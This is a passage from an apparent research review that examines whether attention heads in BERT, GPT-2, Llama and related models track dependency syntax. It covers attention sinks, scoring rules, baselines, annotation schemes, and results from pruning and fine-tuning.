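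If the model gets no marker, the first word, "The", becomes the sink. The row for "dog" becomes .76, .20, .04, so "dog" links to "The" and the head gets credit for a determiner edge by accident. It misses the other three edges. Deleting the first column would recover the links to "old", "dog" and "chased", but would make any edge that involves the first word impossible to find.

Vig and Belinkov did exclude the first token of each sentence. It received 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small on average, and over 97% in some heads. They had a particular reason to remove it, because their score uses all of the attention weight instead of only the strongest links:

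$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \text{dep}(i,j)}{\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}}$$

Here dep(i, j) is 1 if the two tokens share a dependency edge and 0 if they don't. With the first column included, the alignment on the original example matrix is 2.20/5.00, or 44%. Excluding that column raises it to 1.80/3.30, or 55%, even though this removes the determiner edge. The paper keeps self-attention in the calculation, which lowers the score of any head that attends mainly to the current word.

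The published formulas of the later studies leave the first token in, and they differ over self-attention:

| Study | Decoder models | First token | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2 small | Excluded | Included |
| Aoyama and Wilcox | GPT-2, Pythia | Included | Excluded |
| Sashida and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B | Included | Included |

Sashida and colleagues treat the first token specially only when they flatten heads to see what the model loses. For the scores, they argue that rescaling a row has limited impact as long as its largest weight stays in the same place. That is true, but a sink often puts the largest weight on the first token. Judging by the scores, the best heads avoid this problem for many edges. Still, where the first token is a marker, deleting its column could only raise a head's recall, so the scores for decoders are probably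 somewhat low. Including the word itself has a similar effect. For example, if a word's attention weight is .50 on itself and .45 on its parent, the head is scored as missing that edge.

Sinks don't affect all layers equally either. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the last of 4,096 tokens often gave more than half of its attention to the first, except in the two bottom layers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) counts how often a token's largest weight falls on the first token, in models trained for the paper. The share starts low, peaks in the middle layers and drops again towards the end. A strongest-link score that leaves the sink in therefore penalizes heads in the middle layers most. When the top-scoring heads are in shallow layers, as Sashida and colleagues found for some relations in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B,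 the sink may be part of the reason.

Deleting the first token, like deleting BERT's separator, can turn a tiny leftover weight into a prediction where the head had made none. Reporting scores both with and without the first token would be more informative.

A sink can also produce a high score. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) apply the any-link rule to GPT-2 models that they trained from scratch. They measure how often a word's strongest link is to a function word such as "the", but they don't check that link against a parse tree. In a sentence that starts with "the", a head that attended only to the first word would score almost 100%.

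Some newer models have weaker attention sinks by design. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, which uses gates that can shut off a head's output, and GPT-OSS, which has a learned term in the softmax to absorb unneeded attention. A head in one of these models could outscore a head in Llama 3 only because less of its attention goes to the first token.

### Why encoder and decoder scores don't compare

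Sashida and colleagues list BERT-large in the same tables as their three decoders but score it differently. For BERT, they ignore self-attention and count an edge if either word attends most to the other, whereas for the decoders they include self-attention and count an edge only if the later word attends most to the earlier one. BERT also has no ceiling on how many edges one head can find, since "the" and "old" can each attend to "dog" from their own rows, which lets the same head find both edges.

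BERT's rule isn't easier in every respect, because a decoder word has fewer candidates, especially near the start of a sentence. If heads picked words at random in a 20-word sentence, BERT would have two 1-in-19 chances of matching each edge, or about 10% in total. A decoder would have one chance, ranging from 1 in 2 when the later word is second to 1 in 20 when it is last. The average would be about 14% if all these positions were equally common. The rules differ in several ways, and the net effect depends on the relation.

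A decoder head can attend only from a later word to an earlier one, so a dependent can attend to its parent only when the dependent comes second. English subjects usually come before their verbs, so in a decoder the verb has to attend to the subject. The best head in BERT-large matches 67.1% of subject edges, while the best in Llama 3 8B matches only 37.1%. Relative clauses follow the noun they modify, so the dependent can attend to its parent, and there Llama leads by 58.7% to 39.6%. Clark and colleagues had already found that BERT's heads usually track a relation better from dependent to parent. Llama's low score on subjects may therefore reflect English word order as much as any difference in what the models have learned.

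Aoyama and Wilcox stay closer to the method used on BERT, but a decoder has only one weight per pair, while BERT has two. Scoring BERT on its backward weights alone would make the procedures match, but it would exclude every head that tracks a relation by attending forwards. In the encoder example, it would discard the .70 from "dog" to "chased". It is safer to compare each model with a baseline scored by that model's own rule, and then compare the margins.

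## What must a score beat before it counts as evidence of syntax?

A head can match much of a parse tree without tracking syntax. It might always attend to the next word, or to whichever word most often occurs alongside the current one, or it might have scored highest of 1,200 heads by chance. A researcher can measure or calculate the score that each of these would produce and check whether the head does better.

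### Distance

In "The old dog chased cats", a rule that links each word to the next produces the pairs The–old, old–dog, dog–chased and chased–cats. The last three are edges in the tree, so the rule finds 3 of the 4 edges without using any information about the words. It does worse on real text, but Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, found that 49% of the edges in a sample of the *Wall Street Journal* join adjacent words, so the rule would still find about half of them.

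For a single relation, the usual control is the positional baseline. The researcher finds the most common distance from dependent to parent for that relation, then guesses that distance every time. With E_r as the set of edges, each written as a dependent's position i and its parent's position j, the baseline scores

$$\text{baseline}(r) = \max_{\delta}\ \frac{|\{(i,j) \in E_r : j - i = \delta\}|}{|E_r|}$$

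English adjectives usually come right before their nouns, so the baseline for amod always picks the next word as the head. In "The old dog", this correctly links "old" to "dog", but the same rule for det wrongly links "The" to "old". On English PUD, the baseline finds 79% of amod edges but only 57% of det edges, according to Htut and colleagues, so a recall of 80% would be far above the baseline for determiners and barely above it for adjectives. Comparing the baseline with a best-head score is fair in one respect, because both use the relation's label, the baseline to choose a distance and the best-head score to choose a head.

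Beating this baseline rules out a fixed distance as the explanation, but few other explanations. A head that links every word to the next noun would beat it on determiners just by telling nouns from other words. A stricter baseline for determiners would be the nearest noun to the right, and for subjects it could be the nearest verb.

For whole trees, the control is a chain that links each word to the next. In the right-branching version, each word is the parent of the word after it. If the scoring ignores direction, this chain matches 3 of the 4 edges in the example. If direction counts, it matches only chased → cats, while the reverse chain, in which each word is the parent of the word before it, matches 2.

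If the researcher supplies the root, "chased", and points every link in the chain towards it, the directed score rises to 3 of 4. A method that takes the root from the annotated tree therefore needs a baseline that is also given the root. Htut and colleagues gave the true root to BERT's spanning trees but not to their right-branching baseline. Because their scoring ignored direction, the root would not have helped the chain, but it may have helped BERT's trees. They took this into account when they judged BERT's small lead over the chain too weak to show that any head contains a full parse.

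The chain's score depends heavily on the language, ranging from 36% in English and German to 55% in Korean across the 18 PUD treebanks that Ravishankar and colleagues used. They suggest that in languages with rich word endings, such as Korean and Turkish, fewer function words come between the content words that UD links. A UUAS of 50% would be well above the chain's score in English but below it in Korean.

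The baseline score also depends on how researchers prepare the data. For English PUD, Hoover and colleagues report 42% for what should be the same chain. They noticed a smaller discrepancy with another paper and thought differences in data processing might explain it. A baseline copied from another paper can therefore be off by several points, more than the margin by which some heads beat it.

Another control is to remove all edges between adjacent words and score the rest. A head that only attends to the next word then scores zero. In Sashida and colleagues' data, this removes 39% of the edges for the case relation but only 2% for obl. The remaining edges need a new positional baseline, because a head that always attended two words away could still match many of them. In the example, only the edge between "The" and "dog" remains, and such a head would find it.

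An average score can hide a steep drop in accuracy as the distance between linked words grows. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover trees from the internal vectors of Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large. They tested the probes on simple sentences with adverbs between the subject and the verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". At a distance of three words, accuracy on the subject edge had already fallen by about 40 percentage points. The probes also did worse on edges deep in the tree. These results concern probes rather than attention heads, but they are a good reason to report any score by distance.

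### Untrained models

A transformer with random weights has the same layers and heads as a trained one but has learned nothing. If its heads match a relation as often as the trained model's heads do, training can't be the reason for the match.

An untrained copy of BERT-large is an easy baseline to beat. Htut and colleagues found that its best heads matched between 11% and 22% of the edges, depending on the relation. Picking words at random would match about 10% in a 20-word sentence under similar rules, so the architecture by itself seems to contribute little. For adjectives, the untrained model scored 11%, while the positional baseline scored 79%.

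The large gap between those two baselines shows why an untrained model isn't enough as a control. Training produces heads that attend to the next or previous word, and these would beat the untrained model on many relations. If a paper reports only that comparison, its scores may reflect word position rather than syntax.

A more demanding version randomizes everything in the model except the learned word vectors. These vectors can encode that "dog" is a noun and "the" a determiner, but the rest of the model has not learned to combine them. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) used both versions as baselines for probes, along with probes trained on the word vectors alone. The probes on trained models beat all of these baselines by at least 15.9 points of LAS. The same control would help show whether an attention head's score reflects grammar or only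 word class.

### Selection

Suppose that none of a model's heads tracks a certain relation, and that each matches any given edge with probability .2. On average the heads will score .2, but a best-head score reports the luckiest one. With m independent heads and n edges, the expected best is roughly

$$p + z_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the chance rate and z_m is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, for which z_m is about 3.29. With 50 edges, the square root is .057 and the expected best is .2 + 3.29 × .057, or about .39. (The normal approximation is slightly low here, and an exact binomial calculation gives .40.) With 9,000 edges the square root shrinks to .004, and the expected best is only .21.

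| Edges | Best of 144 heads | Best of 1,200 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | .35 | .39 |
| 500 | .25 | .26 |
| 9,000 | .21 | .21 |

The number of edges matters much more than the number of heads. In a real model, some heads behave alike, so the effective number of independent heads is smaller than 1,200. But even cutting it to 144, the number of heads in BERT-base, lowers the expected best score on 50 edges by only four points. When comparing models, a larger one could still appear to track rare relations slightly better just because it has more heads.

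The untrained BERT-large scored highest on csubj, where it matched 6 of the 27 edges (22.2%). If 384 independent heads each had a 10% chance of matching any given edge, we would expect the best head to match about 8, so luck is more than enough to explain the score.

Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by choosing heads on one set of text and scoring them on another, as Limisiewicz and colleagues did. A head that got 39% by luck would then fall to about 20% on average, while one that tracked the relation would keep most of its score. Any other choice based on the scores, such as which direction to read a head in, should also be made on separate text.

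Many studies skip this step, which does little harm when the relations are common. The relations Sashida and colleagues focus on have thousands of edges, and Aoyama and Wilcox's aggregate gives rare relations little weight. Skipping the step matters most in tables that score each relation separately and include rare ones.

### Word association

"Chased" and "cats" are a verb and its object, but they also tend to occur together, and a head could link them for that reason alone. If words that often occur together are usually grammatically related, such a head would score well without tracking grammar.

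Hoover and colleagues tested how far association alone could go. They used language models to measure how much one word in a sentence helps to predict another. In "That theory is realistic", they would hide "realistic" and ask BERT for its probability, then hide "theory" as well and ask again. The logarithm of the ratio is the contextual mutual information (CPMI) of the two words:

$$\text{CPMI}(w_i; w_j) = \log \frac{p(w_i \mid \text{sentence without } w_i)}{p(w_i \mid \text{sentence without } w_i \text{ and } w_j)}$$

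If the probability of "realistic" were .02 with "theory" visible and .005 without it, the ratio would be 4 and the CPMI about 1.4. Hoover and colleagues calculated the CPMI for every pair of words in 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, added the values for the two directions, and found the tree with the highest total among those with no crossing links.

These trees had a UUAS of 38% to 48% across seven transformer models, compared with 22% for random trees and 49% for the chain of neighbours. Most of the correct edges joined adjacent words. BERT-large's trees included 81% of the edges between neighbours but just 13% of the others, compared with 10% for random trees. Replacing the words with their parts of speech, in case word meanings were obscuring the grammar, didn't raise the scores above 48%. In other languages, the UUAS was also around 50% at most.

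Association, at least as these models measure it, therefore seems to be a poor guide to syntax. For non-adjacent words, recall was no higher than 50% for any relation in any model. A head that matches 80% of a relation's non-adjacent edges is probably doing more than linking associated words. The comparison is inexact because a tree has to divide its links among all the relations in a sentence, while a head can specialise in one. Direct objects need extra caution because they were one of the few relations on which the CPMI trees did better than both the random trees and the chain.

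A more direct test breaks the associations between words but keeps the grammar. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is the classic example of a sentence that makes no sense but has an ordinary parse tree. Several researchers have built test sets of such sentences by replacing words in annotated text, then used them to test probes trained on normal text.

Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words with invented ones of the same part of speech, such as "povicated" for "enjoyed". With one kind of probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only word vectors and positions. Results were weaker with a different kind of probe, and GPT-2 scored just below the baseline that links each word to the next.

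Some of the drop may occur because the model has never encountered the invented words. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak used real words instead, turning sentences like "The company is being acquired" into "The freezer is being adjourned". For each sentence, Chervenak chose from ten candidates the one whose words were least likely to occur together. UUAS fell from 76.4% to 52.4%, a larger drop than with invented words.

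Arps and colleagues found much smaller drops. They replaced a word only with words that appeared elsewhere in the treebank with the same relation to their parent and the same kinds of dependents, so a verb that takes no object never got one. In five languages, the UAS of probes fell by 3 to 7 points on multilingual BERT and by 5 to 13 points on mGPT, a multilingual decoder-only model.

| Study | Replacement words | Model | Normal text | Nonsense |
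|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maudslay and Cotterell | Invented | BERT-large | 78.9% (UUAS) | 67.1% |
| Chervenak | Real, chosen to be unrelated | BERT | 76.4% (UUAS) | 52.4% |
| Arps and colleagues | Real, from the same syntactic context | Multilingual BERT | 74.2% (UAS) | 70.4% |

Ungrammatical replacements may explain part of the difference. The probes did worse when Arps and colleagues matched words by part of speech without considering their relations, as Maudslay and Cotterell had. But ungrammatical replacements can't explain all of it, because Chervenak's also had to fit the verb's grammatical pattern. Choosing the least related words probably made Chervenak's test harsher, and the studies also used different probes. The probes kept most of their accuracy in all three studies, but the share that depends on meaning could be anywhere from a twentieth to nearly a third.

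Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of the words in an edge had little effect on whether a probe found the edge, which is a further hint that meaning isn't the main factor. But a word can be surprising in its context and still be closely associated with its parent, so this result doesn't replace the tests on nonsense.

These experiments tested probes, but the same sentences would work for attention heads, since each keeps the parse tree of the original. The results might be easier to interpret, too. A probe is trained on normal sentences, so a drop in its score may reflect word associations that the probe learned but the model doesn't rely on, a possibility Maudslay and Cotterell raise. A head's weights come directly from the model. If a subject head kept its recall on sentences like "The freezer is being adjourned", word associations could not explain its score.

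### Annotation

The score also depends on which tree counts as correct. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), an alternative to Universal Dependencies (UD), makes function words parents. In "chased the cat from the room", SUD links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room", while UD links "chased" directly to "room". A head that attends from "from" to "chased" therefore gets credit under SUD but not under UD. In Sashida and colleagues' data, the best GPT-2 XL head for links between verb and preposition matches 71% of them, and the best head for links between verb and noun matches 41%.

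Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared the two schemes in 13 languages. They trained the same type of probe on UD and SUD versions of each treebank, using vectors from multilingual BERT and from ELMo, an older recurrent model. UD trees fit better on average, by 3 points of UAS in BERT's seventh layer and by 4 when the probe could combine all the layers. For Italian and Japanese the difference was more than 10 points. SUD trees tended to fit better for Basque and Turkish, and to a lesser extent for Finnish.

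The shape of the trees may explain this closer match with UD, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models organise sentences the way UD does. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.9 steps from the root to the furthest word, against 4.2 for UD. UD's advantage was larger in languages whose trees grew taller by more in the switch to SUD (a correlation of .82). Fully supervised parsers did about equally well on both schemes (89.9% and 89.6%), so SUD isn't simply harder to learn.

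This preference may not carry over to attention heads. The probe must place every word at the right distance from every other word, which is probably harder in a tall tree. The strongest-link rule uses one edge at a time, so tree height shouldn't affect it. If anything, heads that favour nearby words might do better on SUD, because its edges are slightly shorter on average (3.00 words against 3.14). The positional baseline would also change, so comparing the schemes would require a separate baseline for each.

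Trees produced by a parser contain the parser's mistakes, which can distort a head's score. Suppose a head finds the right parent for 80% of words and the parser does so for 92%, about what the Llama-based parsers in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format* reach on the English Web Treebank. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right for about 74% of words, so the head's measured score will be too low. But the mistakes may well be related. In "chased the cat from the room", a parser might attach "room" to "cat" because it is closer, and a head that favours nearby nouns would do the same, so the score would count their shared mistake as correct.

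Human annotation changes over time. GPT-4o, used as a parser, scored 93.7% on release 2.2 of the English Web Treebank and 95.2% on release 2.15, probably partly because the trees were corrected. A difference of a point or two between heads scored on different releases may therefore not show that one head tracks syntax better than the other.

### A checklist

For a sound measurement of whether a head's attention matches a tree, a researcher should:

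1. Choose the heads, and the direction in which to read them, on one set of sentences and score them on another.
2. Report how many edges each relation has.
3. Calculate the positional baseline, or the chain of neighbours for whole trees, from the same prepared sentences, with the same root and the same treatment of direction.
4. Score non-adjacent edges separately, against their own baseline.
5. Put an untrained copy of the model through the whole procedure, including the choice of heads.
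6. Repeat the scoring on nonsense sentences that keep the original trees.
7. Use human-annotated trees, name the release, and check whether the result holds under both UD and SUD.

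## What do the heads of encoder models track?

Most research on syntax in transformers has used encoders. Graichen and colleagues found that 59% of studies covered only bidirectional models such as BERT, and just 13% compared them with decoders. The main results on individual heads date from 2019 to 2021, and current work on decoders builds on them. Single encoder heads track some relations, especially objects and determiners, far better than word position can explain, but no single head comes close to recovering a whole tree.

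### Which relations have a head of their own

Voita and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French, each with 48 encoder heads. They called a head syntactic if its accuracy on a relation was at least 10% higher than the positional baseline, and positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. They tested only four relations, some of which affect word endings in the target languages.

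The table compares their English-to-Russian results with those for BERT and RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was trained for longer on more text. Each cell gives the best head's accuracy, followed by the positional baseline in brackets.

| Relation | Translation, WMT data | Translation, film subtitles | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (nsubj) | 52 (35) | 77 (45) | 58.5 (45.5) | 60.7 (40.4) | 50.2 (40.4) |
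| Object (obj) | 78 (41) | 84 (46) | 86.8 (40.0) | 86.4 (40.5) | 69.3 (40.5) |
| Determiner (det) | not tested | not tested | 94.3 (51.7) | 96.3 (56.7) | 74.4 (56.7) |
| Adjective (amod) | 82 (72) | 81 (80) | 75.6 (68.3) | 84.0 (78.7) | 79.3 (78.7) |
| Adverb (advmod) | 52 (46) | 42 (33) | 48.8 (40.2) | 62.6 (57.6) | 58.5 (57.6) |

The BERT-base column comes from Clark and colleagues and the last two from Htut and colleagues. The three studies differ in their texts, annotation and treatment of direction, so the leads over the baselines are more comparable across studies than the raw scores.

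Objects have the largest lead in every column, from 29 to 47 points. Determiners also do well. Subjects are less consistent, and even in BERT-large the best head misses about four in ten.

The best heads for adjectives and adverbs barely beat their baselines, but for adjectives this is partly because the baseline is already high. BERT-large's best head must find about a quarter of the adjective edges that the next-word guess misses, or more if it misses any that the guess gets right. Adjective edges may also be split between two heads, and a best-head score counts only one of them. Limisiewicz and colleagues found one BERT head that links adjectives to nouns up to two words away and another that links them over longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy".

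The two translation columns differ most on subjects. Voita and colleagues suspected that this was because Russian verbs change their endings with grammatical person. First- and second-person subjects make up 53% of subjects in the subtitles but only 9% in the WMT data, so tracking them is more useful for translating subtitles. This is plausible, but the subtitle sentences are also shorter (8 tokens on average, against 24), and the subtitle model had more than twice as much training data. Shorter sentences and more training data don't raise accuracy on every relation, though. When the verb attends to its object, accuracy is 61% on the subtitles and 78% on the WMT data.

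Clark and colleagues tested many more relations, comparing the best head for each with a baseline. One of the largest leads was for passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was sold" (82.5% against 40.5%). The best heads scored 80.5% against 47.7% on possessives, and 76.3% against 34.6% on links between a preposition and its noun. For noun compounds such as "stock market", the best head was no better than guessing the next word (70.4% against 70.2%). Clauses that serve as the complement of a verb were unusual because the best head had a large lead but a low score (48.8% against 12.4%). Some of these relations are in the published results because heads do well on them, so the results look better than they would for a random selection of relations.

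The tenth head in layer 4 was the best for noun compounds, adjectives, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries. In English, all four kinds of dependent usually come shortly before their parent, so it seems unlikely that this head has learned four separate relations. It may just link a word to the next noun or main verb. That would also explain why it does so much better than the next-word guess on passive auxiliaries, since an adverb can come between the auxiliary and its verb.

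Clark and colleagues found it striking that such behaviour emerged from training on unlabelled text, but they noted that heads only slightly improve on the baseline for many relations and concluded that individual heads do not capture dependency structure as a whole. In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) uses the same heads as evidence that language models process syntax in a nearly discrete way. In one head, for example, almost all the attention from "its" goes to the noun it belongs to. Boleda also notes that other heads spread their attention broadly. A best-head score can't distinguish these two kinds of head, because a parent with a weight of .30 counts the same as one with .99, provided that no other word has more.

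Htut and colleagues found similarly mixed results in BERT-large. Its best head for case, the relation between a preposition and its noun, scored 88.8% against a baseline of 38.7%. For nmod, which links a noun to another noun that modifies it, the best head scored 66.7% against a baseline of 35.4%. For obl, which links a verb to a noun phrase, the best head scored only 32.1% against a baseline of 24.0%. The case and obl scores are within a point of those Sashida and colleagues found on a different treebank.

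RoBERTa scored lower than BERT-large on almost every relation, even though it is generally the stronger model, so better language modelling doesn't necessarily produce heads that match parse trees more closely. The result also depends on the method, because RoBERTa scored higher than BERT when Htut and colleagues extracted spanning trees and scored the same kinds of edges. Perhaps a word's parent often has the second-largest weight in RoBERTa. That edge wouldn't count under the strongest-link rule, but a spanning tree could still include it.

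### What pruning left standing

Voita and colleagues also asked which heads a translation model could do without. They first used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a predicted word back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed. In each layer, a few heads contributed far more than the rest. Many of these were positional or syntactic, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

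They then pruned the encoder by multiplying each head's output by a gate, g, between 0 and 1. A gate of 0 removes the head. Ideally, training would minimise the translation error plus a penalty for each open gate, but the number of open gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore made each gate random and penalised its probability of being open:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \bigl(1 - P(g_i = 0)\bigr)$$

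A larger λ closes more gates. In practice each gate ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. Voita and colleagues started from a trained model and kept the decoder fixed, which prevented the decoder from taking over the functions of the removed encoder heads.

The encoder needed few of its heads. On the WMT data, a model with 10 of the 48 encoder heads scored within 0.15 BLEU points of the full model, which scored about 30. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. On the subtitles, a model with only 4 encoder heads lost 0.25 BLEU points.

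The specialised heads tended to remain after pruning. With 17 heads left, the subtitle model still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified. Limisiewicz and Mareček reported that syntactic heads made up 17% of all heads before pruning and 40% after three-quarters of the heads were removed. The number of syntactic heads fell from about 8 to 5, while the number of other heads fell from about 40 to 7.

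This is better evidence of importance than a match with a parse tree, but the model continued to train while the gates closed, and some heads changed their function. Positional heads, for example, began to track syntactic relations as well. The experiment therefore shows which functions an encoder keeps when it has fewer heads, and the original model may have relied on its heads in different proportions. Pruning also gave better quality than training a small model from scratch. When the decoder was pruned too, the smallest WMT model scored 28.90, compared with 28.41 for a model of the same shape trained from scratch.

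### Why one head doesn't give a whole tree

BERT-base's best single head scored 34.5%, which Clark and colleagues described as not much better than the 26.3% scored by a right-branching chain. The spanning trees that Htut and colleagues built from BERT and RoBERTa also scored only slightly higher than the chain.

A head that specialises in one relation is bound to do badly on this test. In "The old dog chased cats", a head that tracks objects perfectly would supply the edge between "chased" and "cats", but the tree needs three more edges. The algorithm has to choose those from the other words' attention weights, which may be tiny and unrelated to grammar.

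Linking each word to the next one recovers over a third of the dependency edges in English without tracking any syntactic relation. To do much better, a head would have to track several common relations at once with only one query matrix and one key matrix, whereas a model with hundreds of heads can use a different head for each relation. Clark and colleagues trained a probe on all 144 heads, using word vectors to help it choose between them, and it found the right parent for 77% of words.

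Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT has specialist heads for some relations but no generalist head that can parse a sentence.

### The same heads in different languages

English has fairly fixed word order, so a head that relies on position can seem to track syntax. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore tested multilingual BERT (mBERT), a version of BERT-base trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on parallel sentences in 18 of them. They built undirected trees from each of mBERT's 144 heads and compared the best head in each language with a chain linking each word to the next.

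| Language | Chain | Best head | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 13 |
| German | 36 | 49 | 13 |
| Swedish | 39 | 51 | 12 |
| English | 36 | 47 | 11 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 9 |
| Finnish | 42 | 48 | 6 |
| Turkish | 52 | 55 | 3 |
| Hindi | 46 | 48 | 2 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 1 |

The best head beat the chain in all 18 languages, by an average of 6.4 points. But in eight of them, including Arabic, Italian and Japanese, the lead was three points or less. Ravishankar and colleagues suspected that tokenization was partly responsible in Chinese and Japanese, because mBERT splits many of their words into single characters, and some heads may be joining these back together. They had no explanation for the small leads in French and Italian.

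The same heads often did best in different languages. The eighth head in layer 10 gave the best trees in seven languages, including English, Czech, Finnish and Russian. The ninth head in layer 3 found 60% of subjects in English and 52% in Hindi. The Hindi result is more impressive because Hindi verbs usually come at the end of the sentence, with the object and its modifiers between the subject and the verb. Guessing the most common distance finds only 10% of Hindi subjects, compared with 39% in English, so the head can't be relying on a fixed distance.

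The best head for objects varied more from language to language. Across all 18 languages, the best heads averaged 64% on objects and 58% on subjects, compared with 88% on determiners and 85% on adjectives.

The best head for French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese was the third in layer 2, which beat the chain by only one or two points and may mostly link neighbouring words. A head with the same number also appears in *Syntactic Analysis in Transformers through Attention Heads*, a study of Brazilian Portuguese in which Oliveira, Claro and Cavalcante compared mBERT with BERTimbau, a Portuguese BERT. With a linguist's help, they wrote 42 sentences covering passives, reflexives, subordinate clauses and unusual word orders, and measured how much attention each subject gave to its verb.

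In BERTimbau, the third head in layer 2 ranked first for most constructions, with average weights from .83 to nearly 1, and Oliveira and colleagues described it as a general-purpose tracker of subjects and verbs. However, they had no positional baseline, and in many of their sentences the verb comes right after the subject, as in "O Congresso aprovou a reforma" ("Congress approved the reform"). The head dropped out of the top three in passives such as "Uma bebida foi oferecida" ("A drink was offered"), where an auxiliary separates the subject from the main verb, as one would expect of a head that attends to the next word.

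The whole-tree scores also suggest this. Three heads in BERTimbau and the same three in mBERT all had a UUAS of exactly 45.79%. Six heads that tracked syntax in different ways would hardly make the same number of mistakes, but heads that always attend to the next or the previous word would all produce the same chain, and therefore the same score. (That both models have these heads in the same places suggests that BERTimbau's training started from mBERT's weights.)

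The ninth head in layer 6 is a more promising candidate, reaching 58.03% in mBERT and 54.39% in BERTimbau. It ranked only fifth in mBERT and eighth in BERTimbau because Oliveira and colleagues subtracted a penalty for spreading attention over several words, and positional heads spread theirs very little. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that 42 sentences are too few to generalise from, and that disabling the heads would better test whether the models use them.

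### How far do the studies disagree?

Htut and colleagues found no head that could parse, whereas Ravishankar and colleagues reported that full trees from single heads score above the baseline. Much of this disagreement is about how large a lead over the baseline matters. Clark and colleagues considered an 8-point lead over the chain small, while Ravishankar and colleagues took leads of 1 to 13 points as a sign that attention regularly captures some structure beyond word order. They also wrote that trees from mBERT's attention seem unable to exceed 50% to 60% accuracy, so they were not claiming that a head can parse. In English, their best head missed more than half of the edges.

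The threshold also affects how many heads count as syntactic. Limisiewicz and Mareček's survey gives 0% to 8% for Raganato and Tiedemann's translation models, 15% to 19% for those of Voita and colleagues, and 46% for the BERT models that Limisiewicz and colleagues studied. These studies used different tests as well as different models. Raganato and Tiedemann looked for whole trees, which is much harder than matching one relation.

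Even the rule of Voita and colleagues is ambiguous, because 10% could mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the baseline. Their best adverb head on the WMT data scores 52% against a baseline of 46%, so it passes only on the second reading. A ten-point rule applied to the results of Htut and colleagues would count BERT-large's best subject head as syntactic but exclude RoBERTa's, which beats its baseline by 9.8 points. It would also count BERT-large's best head for adverbial clauses, which beats its baseline by 16 points but finds only 27% of the edges.

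Thresholds can't account for all the differences between studies. On the English PUD treebank, with scoring that ignored direction, Ravishankar and colleagues found a clear lead, while Htut and colleagues found a slight one. The two studies used different models and built their trees differently. Only Htut and colleagues' method depended on which way a head attends. Running both methods on the same model would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

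### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task, might make the heads match parse trees more closely if the task depends on grammar. To test this, Htut and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT-large to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, using the CoLA dataset, and another to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using MNLI.

Fine-tuning on CoLA barely changed the best-head scores. The change was less than 2.5 points for every relation except csubj, where it was a single edge. MNLI slightly lowered most scores but raised those for adverbial clauses (from 26.6% to 34.5%) and csubj (from 48.1% to 63.0%). Htut and colleagues suggested that a task about meaning encourages links over longer distances. The result for adverbial clauses is more persuasive support for this than the csubj result, which is weak because it amounts to four more edges out of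 27, two of which the case-sensitive version of BERT already found without fine-tuning.

Ravishankar and colleagues added a parser on top of mBERT and trained the two together on all 18 treebanks, a task that requires the tree itself. In other runs they updated only one part of mBERT, such as its query matrices, and froze the rest. The table gives the best head's UUAS after training, with the average calculated from their results for each language.

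| Part of mBERT trained | English | Average of 18 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before fine-tuning) | 47 | 49 |
| Keys | 53 | 55 |
| Queries | 66 | 63 |
| Keys and queries | 65 | 63 |
| Values | 64 | 64 |
| Dense layers | 60 | 60 |
| Everything | 71 | 66 |

A single head can therefore encode much of a tree if trained to do so. The improvement ranged from 25 points or more in Czech, German, Spanish and Portuguese to none in Turkish, and scores fell in Japanese and Chinese. Part of the gain may be memorisation, because the models appear to have been scored on the same sentences they were trained on.

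Training only the value matrices worked as well as training the queries and keys, which surprised Ravishankar and colleagues, since a head calculates its attention weights from queries and keys alone. The likely explanation is that values in a lower layer change the token vectors from which higher layers calculate their queries and keys. This fits the finding that when only the values were trained, the best head was in the last layer for most languages.

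The parsers were about equally good at finding each word's parent whichever part of mBERT could change during training, even though the average score of the best head's trees ranged from 55% to 66%. A parser built on mBERT evidently doesn't need any single head to match the parse tree.

### How much text the heads need

In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) studied how much training text BERT needs before syntax-tracking heads appear. They trained small versions with 32 heads on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, each 128 tokens long, and scored every model at the point in training where it did best on held-out text. The largest set has about 7.7 million tokens, compared with the 3.3 billion used for the original BERT.

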